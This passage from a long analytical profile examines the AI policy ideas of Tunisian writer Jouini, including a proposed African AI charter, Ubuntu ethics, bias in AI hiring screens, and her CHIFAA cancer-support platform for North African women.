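Her list of countries that had published a national AI strategy by 2024 is also mistaken. She names Mauritius, Egypt, Tunisia and South Africa, but Tunisia had not yet finished its full strategy, and she leaves out Senegal, whose policies she had studied.

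In a Glamour interview from the same period, she warned of "algorithmic governance without representation", by which she meant that systems designed elsewhere would make decisions about Africans who had no say in them. The phrase recalls the American colonists' complaint about taxation. Better data cannot solve the lack of representation, because even an accurate system may be illegitimate if the people subject to it cannot challenge or change it.

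With Nkhwashu, Jouini focused on language, saying that Africa has almost 2,000 languages and cannot rely on a single model. Training people in Arabic, as she had done, is fairly cheap, but building models for hundreds of languages with little written text is much harder, and she did not say which should come first. Her emphasis is common in the region. The Global Center on AI Governance found that African universities and civil society groups prioritized cultural and linguistic diversity more than their counterparts elsewhere did.

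### What a charter would add

The iAfrica article does not mention the Continental AI Strategy, which African Union ministers had adopted in Accra in July 2024, even though the strategy covers many of the same topics.

| Jouini's pillar | Nearest provisions in the Continental AI Strategy |
|---|---|
| Data ownership and protection, with rights to consent, transparency and redress | AI regulation at national and regional level; high-quality, diverse datasets |
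| Ethical guidelines built on human rights and Ubuntu | Ethical principles that respect human rights and African values, with Ubuntu as an example |
| Public infrastructure, including open-source platforms and shared data | Data centres, cloud services and high-performance computing |
| Regional AI councils to oversee strategy, funding and coordination | Regional cooperation between governments, universities, business, media and civil society |
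| AI education from primary school to university | AI skills in schools, colleges, workplaces and the wider population |

The strategy is broader, with fifteen areas for action that also include agriculture, health, AI safety and private investment. Under the strategy, the African Union Commission is to write a five-year implementation plan. A charter would add very little if it only repeated the strategy's aims.

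A charter's main advantage over a strategy, which only makes recommendations, could be legal force, because African Union charters are often treaties that bind the states that ratify them. Jouini does not say whether she has a treaty in mind. In the second edition of GIRAI, the Global Center on AI Governance found that only 21% of the 170 cases in which African frameworks addressed a topic were legally enforceable, which gives some support for a treaty.

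However, treaties can take years to come into force. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in Malabo in 2014, but it took effect only in June 2023, after fifteen states had ratified it. If an AI charter also took nine years, circumstances would be very different by the time it applied. The convention gives people rights over their personal data, including rights to see and correct it, so part of Jouini's first pillar is already in a treaty. Persuading more states to ratify and enforce that convention might achieve more than drafting a new charter.

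Her demand that "Africans must own their data" goes further, but it could mean ownership by individuals or by states. Individuals who own their data as property can presumably sell it, and a poor person may sell it cheaply to the companies she worries about. Citizens will need protection from the state if the state owns their data. A right to consent and redress that nobody can sign away would probably serve her purpose better than ownership.

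The regional councils may be the most useful part of the proposal. Through them, small countries could share specialists and negotiate with suppliers together, which would answer some of the objections about cost. Jouini gives the councils responsibility for funding but does not say where the money would come from or whether they could overrule a government.

### Can Ubuntu settle a dispute?

Ubuntu clearly appeals to Jouini, who has argued since 2015 that people should develop their own frameworks. But it comes from southern Africa, and she is a Tunisian writing about a continent with many ethical traditions. Basing a charter on it could repeat, on a smaller scale, the imposition she objects to. She seems to allow for this in Glamour by also mentioning teranga, a Senegalese value of hospitality and generosity.

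It is harder to work out what people should do under Ubuntu when they disagree. For example, a hospital might want to train a diagnostic system on a rural district's medical records. The chief and most residents might agree because the nearest specialist is hours away, while one woman refuses to let the hospital use her records.

Jouini's article supports both sides. Its first pillar gives the woman a right to consent, but its account of Ubuntu gives weight to the collective good and a role to traditional leaders. The woman would probably lose if Ubuntu is understood as the African Union describes it, as a value that "respects collective community over individuality".

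Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, call much of the writing on Ubuntu and trust in AI "somewhat superficial". They argue that African communitarian thought joins solidarity with respect for each person's dignity, and they reject the idea that Ubuntu simply puts the group first. They replace the principle of respect for autonomy with "respect for persons", which takes account of both a person's relationships and her choices. They argue that taking people's data from the internet without consent violates this principle, and they want people to be able to remove their data from any model.

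By that standard, the hospital should leave the woman's records out. This seems right, but an ordinary consent rule would have given the same answer. Ubuntu contributes more earlier in the project. Amugongo and colleagues want developers to build long relationships with communities and to document whom they consulted and how they used what they heard. Had the hospital done this, it might have learned why the woman objected and changed the project to meet her concern.

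Genetic data is a better case for a relational ethic, because one person's sample also reveals something about her relatives. Individual consent fits this poorly, and Ubuntu gives a reason to involve the family. But Ubuntu does not determine what should happen if a brother agrees and a sister objects, so someone has to write a rule for such disagreements.

Jouini worked on the campaign against child marriage in places where families and local leaders often defended the custom. Her experience shows why a charter that gives traditional leaders a part in governing AI should make clear that they cannot override an individual's basic rights. Jouini wants the charter's ethical guidelines to rest on both human rights and Ubuntu, but she does not say which prevails when they conflict.

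## The 2026 resilience essay, the CHIFAA health project and current posts

Jouini returned to Ubuntu in January 2026, as one of several traditions in a more personal argument. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, in North Carolina, had asked how people could stay resilient as AI played a larger part in their lives, and it published more than 200 answers in the report *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. Jouini (2026) wrote as a cancer survivor and argued that resilience depends on how institutions design their systems as well as on how well individuals cope.

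Jouini wrote that AI increasingly influences decisions about health, jobs, money and access to care, but the data behind it poorly represents many women, particularly those with chronic illnesses. She called this a "silent digital condition" and summed it up as "Invisible data = invisible women." She also worried that when the data does include an illness, companies can use the diagnosis to judge whether someone is employable, insurable or productive.

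These two worries conflict, because fixing missing data means collecting more information about women who have been ill, while stopping a diagnosis from counting against a woman means employers and insurers must know less about her. Both are possible if researchers study illness across large groups and employers never see an individual's record, but Jouini does not draw this distinction. The distinction matters because people often propose more inclusive data as the remedy for biased AI, and in this case it could make things worse.

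### The rejected job applicant

Jouini's main example is a job applicant who has recovered from cancer. The employer screens candidates with AI, and the software treats her time out of work as a sign that she may be less productive. She never gets an interview, and no human reads her file.

The woman is hypothetical, but employers have used a cruder version of this system for years. Joseph Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2021 that about half of the companies they surveyed automatically rejected applicants with employment gaps of more than six months. This requires only a filter that someone has switched on, not AI. The filter registers the gap accurately but ignores the reason for it, so the problem isn't really missing data.

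A system trained on a company's past hiring decisions might learn the same rule, treating a gap as a bad sign, without anyone writing it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites the best-known precedent, an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

Employers have since begun to evaluate applicants with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that nobody built these models for hiring. Recent evidence about them is more encouraging. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on the statement that candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as those without one, and on the opposite statement. All ten leaned overall towards the first statement, several of them strongly, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

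Three of them were less consistent. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, for instance, slightly disagreed with the favourable statement and were positive overall only because they rejected the unfavourable one. The wording of an employer's instructions could therefore affect how these models treat a real candidate.

The test also measured opinions rather than choices. A model whose answers support equal treatment in the abstract may still pick the résumé without a gap when a recruiter asks it to choose between two. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a similar case involving disability, in which Glazko and colleagues gave ChatGPT two versions of one résumé. The first included a leadership award, a scholarship and a presentation that mentioned a disability, and the second left them out. ChatGPT usually picked the second, although it listed fewer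 achievements, and the strength of the bias varied with the disability.

An employment gap is a different signal, but the result is relevant to how Jouini's applicant could handle hers. A filter may reject her if she leaves the gap unexplained, but explaining it by mentioning cancer may also lead a language model to score her lower.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have examined whether screening systems reject people because of gaps, so her example is realistic for simple filters but unproven for language models.

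It is also unclear how much a human reader would help. *BiasLab* cites research by Stewart that associates interrupted careers with wage penalties of up to 31% for returning mothers, and employers can impose those without AI. A recruiter can at least ask why a career was interrupted. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission holds employers liable for discriminatory outcomes whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. But an applicant who never learns why she was rejected will struggle to complain, so Jouini's call for transparency is probably the most useful of her remedies here.

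The problem might continue after someone is hired. *Fairness Is Not Enough* also cites a Resume Builder survey in which half of managers used AI to inform decisions about their staff, including promotions, raises and dismissals.

### Ubuntu, Hikma and Ibn Khaldun

Jouini blames the problem partly on the values behind the technology. She argues that Western companies build AI for efficiency, optimisation and market performance, and neglect more communal ideas of well-being. As alternatives, she offers Ubuntu, the thought of the fourteenth-century historian and philosopher Ibn Khaldun, and Hikma (Arabic for "wisdom"), which she describes as the Islamic tradition that moral reflection should guide knowledge and power.

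An ordinary rule against discrimination would already protect the applicant if the filter is wrong about her, so the traditions matter more if it is right. Suppose a company found that people returning from serious illness took slightly more days off in their first year. An objection based on accuracy would fail, and a company that cared only about efficiency would keep the filter. Ubuntu, which Jouini associates with care and mutual responsibility, would still give the company a reason to interview her, because a community plausibly owes its members a way back after an illness. Hikma supports much the same conclusion, since Jouini takes it to require asking both whether a system works and whether it serves human dignity.

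However, many Western countries have reached a similar conclusion in their disability laws, which require employers to make reasonable adjustments for people who need them. The contrast between Western and other values is therefore less sharp than Jouini suggests.

Ibn Khaldun, who was born in Tunis, argued in the *Muqaddimah*, the introduction to his world history, that injustice ruins civilisations. Much of his case was economic. When rulers seize property or force people to work, their subjects lose the incentive to produce, and the state's revenue shrinks.

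Jouini applies this to AI systems that encode bias or concentrate power without accountability, and writes that they "erode the social fabric". The parallel works best if women who expect automatic rejection stop applying for jobs, so employers lose capable workers and families lose income. She gives no evidence that this is happening, and one company's filter has far less power than a medieval sultan. But if many employers buy the same few products, those products could reject the same woman for most of the jobs she might do.

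Her recommendations are general. She wants communities, policymakers, technologists and researchers to work together on transparency and accountability. She also wants people to understand how algorithms affect them, and schools to teach ethics, philosophy and culture alongside technology. She considers this more urgent now that AI agents can plan and act on their own, and insists that "the human being must remain at the center of both design and decision".

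In hiring, that principle could mean that a person reads every application, or only that a person approves the filter's settings. Jouini does not say which she means. If a person only approves the settings, the woman in the example still gets no interview. Having someone read every application would take up most of the time that a company with thousands of applicants hoped to save. A right to request human review after an automated rejection would take less staff time, and European data protection law already contains a limited version of that right.

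### CHIFAA

Jouini's health project, CHIFAA (from the Arabic for "healing"), is an AI platform for women with cancer in North Africa and the Arab world. According to the July 2026 La Presse profile, which allAfrica republished, the project grew out of her own experience of care, which confirmed for her that most digital health tools rest on Western data and social assumptions.

According to the profile, such tools tend to miss the difficulties that illness may bring for Tunisian, Algerian, Moroccan, Libyan and Egyptian women, including social taboos, worries about marriage and motherhood, money trouble and fear of losing a job. They also tend to miss that many women lack reliable information in their own language, which is the problem CHIFAA addresses most directly.

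CHIFAA's main component is an AI companion that is meant to give patients clear information about their illness, treatments, rights and available help. It is intended to complement doctors, not replace them, but that boundary may be hard to keep in practice. A woman who asks whether a side effect is common might then ask whether she can skip tomorrow's dose, which is a request for medical advice. She might ask the companion because it will be on her phone, while her doctor may be hours away.

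Jouini leads a team from several African countries. Chaker Essid, a researcher in AI and language processing, directs the work on North African languages and dialects. Adnan Fhima, a doctor with more than fifteen years of clinical experience, is responsible for the quality of the medical content. Faten Abbassi works on AI systems and databases, and Abou Al-Kacem Ben Arab handles digital development and communication. The wider team includes data governance specialists. The profile mentions no lawyers, although the companion is supposed to explain patients' rights, which differ between countries.

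Essid's part may be the hardest. Spoken Arabic differs greatly between Morocco and Egypt, and people often write their dialect in Latin letters, with numerals for sounds the Latin alphabet lacks. Standard Arabic would be easier for the team but less natural for patients, and some women cannot read it. A text-only companion would not reach these women, a group Jouini knows from her work in rural Mauritania. It is also unclear whether the North African languages in the plan include Amazigh.

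Fhima's task depends on how the companion works. One doctor can check a fixed library of articles, but a language model generates a new answer each time, and nobody can approve them all in advance. The team could limit the risk by restricting the model to approved material, though it might still summarise that material badly.

CHIFAA is probably still in development. La Presse describes the companion in the present tense, as though patients could already use it, but also says the team aims to build the technology. No launch date, user numbers, evaluation or other obvious sign of a working service appears to be public. It could be anything from a detailed plan to a prototype that a few people are testing.

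A useful evaluation would compare CHIFAA with the general chatbots that patients can already consult in Arabic. Doctors could rate the answers to real questions in several dialects, without knowing which system produced them, and look especially for dangerous omissions. La Presse stresses that the team designed CHIFAA for these women from the start rather than adapting an imported product. Jouini has long argued for local design, and this comparison would test that argument fairly. CHIFAA might do better on dialect, local services and social context, while a larger foreign model did better on medicine. Adding local material to the foreign model might then help patients most.

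CHIFAA is also in some tension with the essay. The essay criticizes the lack of data about women, whereas CHIFAA mainly gives women information. The project could help fill that gap if the team studied patients' questions. But a patient who asks the companion about her treatment and her fear of dismissal creates the kind of record that Jouini does not want employers or insurers to see. How long the team keeps these conversations, and who can read them, may matter to users as much as the quality of the answers.

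La Presse also presents a project called HIKMA AI as a practical extension of Jouini's ideas about wisdom and human dignity. Nobody else appears to have written about it.

### The She Shapes AI award

In April 2026 Jouini won the Thought Leadership in AI category of the She Shapes AI Global Awards, an international prize for women in responsible AI. The organisers chose 28 finalists and 10 winners from 250 applications, and announced the winners at the London School of Economics, according to Pioneers Post's *Award-winning women recognised for their leadership in shaping responsible AI* (2026). The organisers recognised Jouini for a "decolonial approach to AI policy" that brings Arab, Muslim and African perspectives into global discussions.

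Pioneers Post, a social enterprise magazine, was a media partner of the first awards in 2025, so it is well placed to know who won but has some interest in praising the winners.

The award is better evidence of Jouini's standing than of her effect on policy. The previous winner in the category, Elizabeth Adams, had campaigned for a facial recognition ban that Minneapolis adopted in 2021, according to Pioneers Post's *What do you call a room full of women who work in AI?* (2025). Jouini's award citation includes neither a comparable policy change nor CHIFAA. Several other 2026 winners had widely used products, including a chatbot that helps survivors of domestic violence in 172 countries, but the thought leadership category is for people who shape how others think about AI.

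### Posts in 2026

The July profile is the latest dated account of Jouini's positions, so some may have changed by the end of the year. It lists her as vice-president of AFRIA and as a research fellow at the Global Center on AI Governance, where she contributes to the African Observatory on Responsible AI. The Center describes her focus there as gender equity and African-led innovation in Francophone Africa. Elon University's note on her January essay and the report of her award in May also connect her to the Center, so her post there is the best documented of her current ones.

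La Presse also calls her a "practitioner member" of Stanford University's programme in ethics, technology and public policy. Stanford has run a course on these subjects for working professionals, so this probably means she was a student on it and does not work for the university. No other source confirms La Presse's description.

The Microsoft position is also a form of training. La Presse reports that Jouini is in the first cohort of Microsoft Elevate Changemaker Fellows, which it describes as an international network of people committed to responsible AI. According to Microsoft Elevate's *Changemaker Fellowship*, each cohort has about 25 fellows, all of them staff of non-profits, UN bodies or intergovernmental organisations. They spend three to five hours a week for ten weeks writing a plan for their own organisation to adopt AI.

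Microsoft notified the first cohort by 19 June 2026, so the course had probably finished by the autumn. The course is slightly at odds with Jouini's warnings about dependence on foreign technology companies, although learning from Microsoft does not commit her to buying from it.

It is less clear whether she still works at AUDA-NEPAD. Elon's note from January describes her as the agency's digital communication officer, but La Presse refers to her time there in the past tense in July. The simplest explanation is that she left in the first half of 2026, in which case both accounts could have been correct when published. The Microsoft fellowship does not show whether she is still there, because she could have qualified through either the agency or a non-profit.
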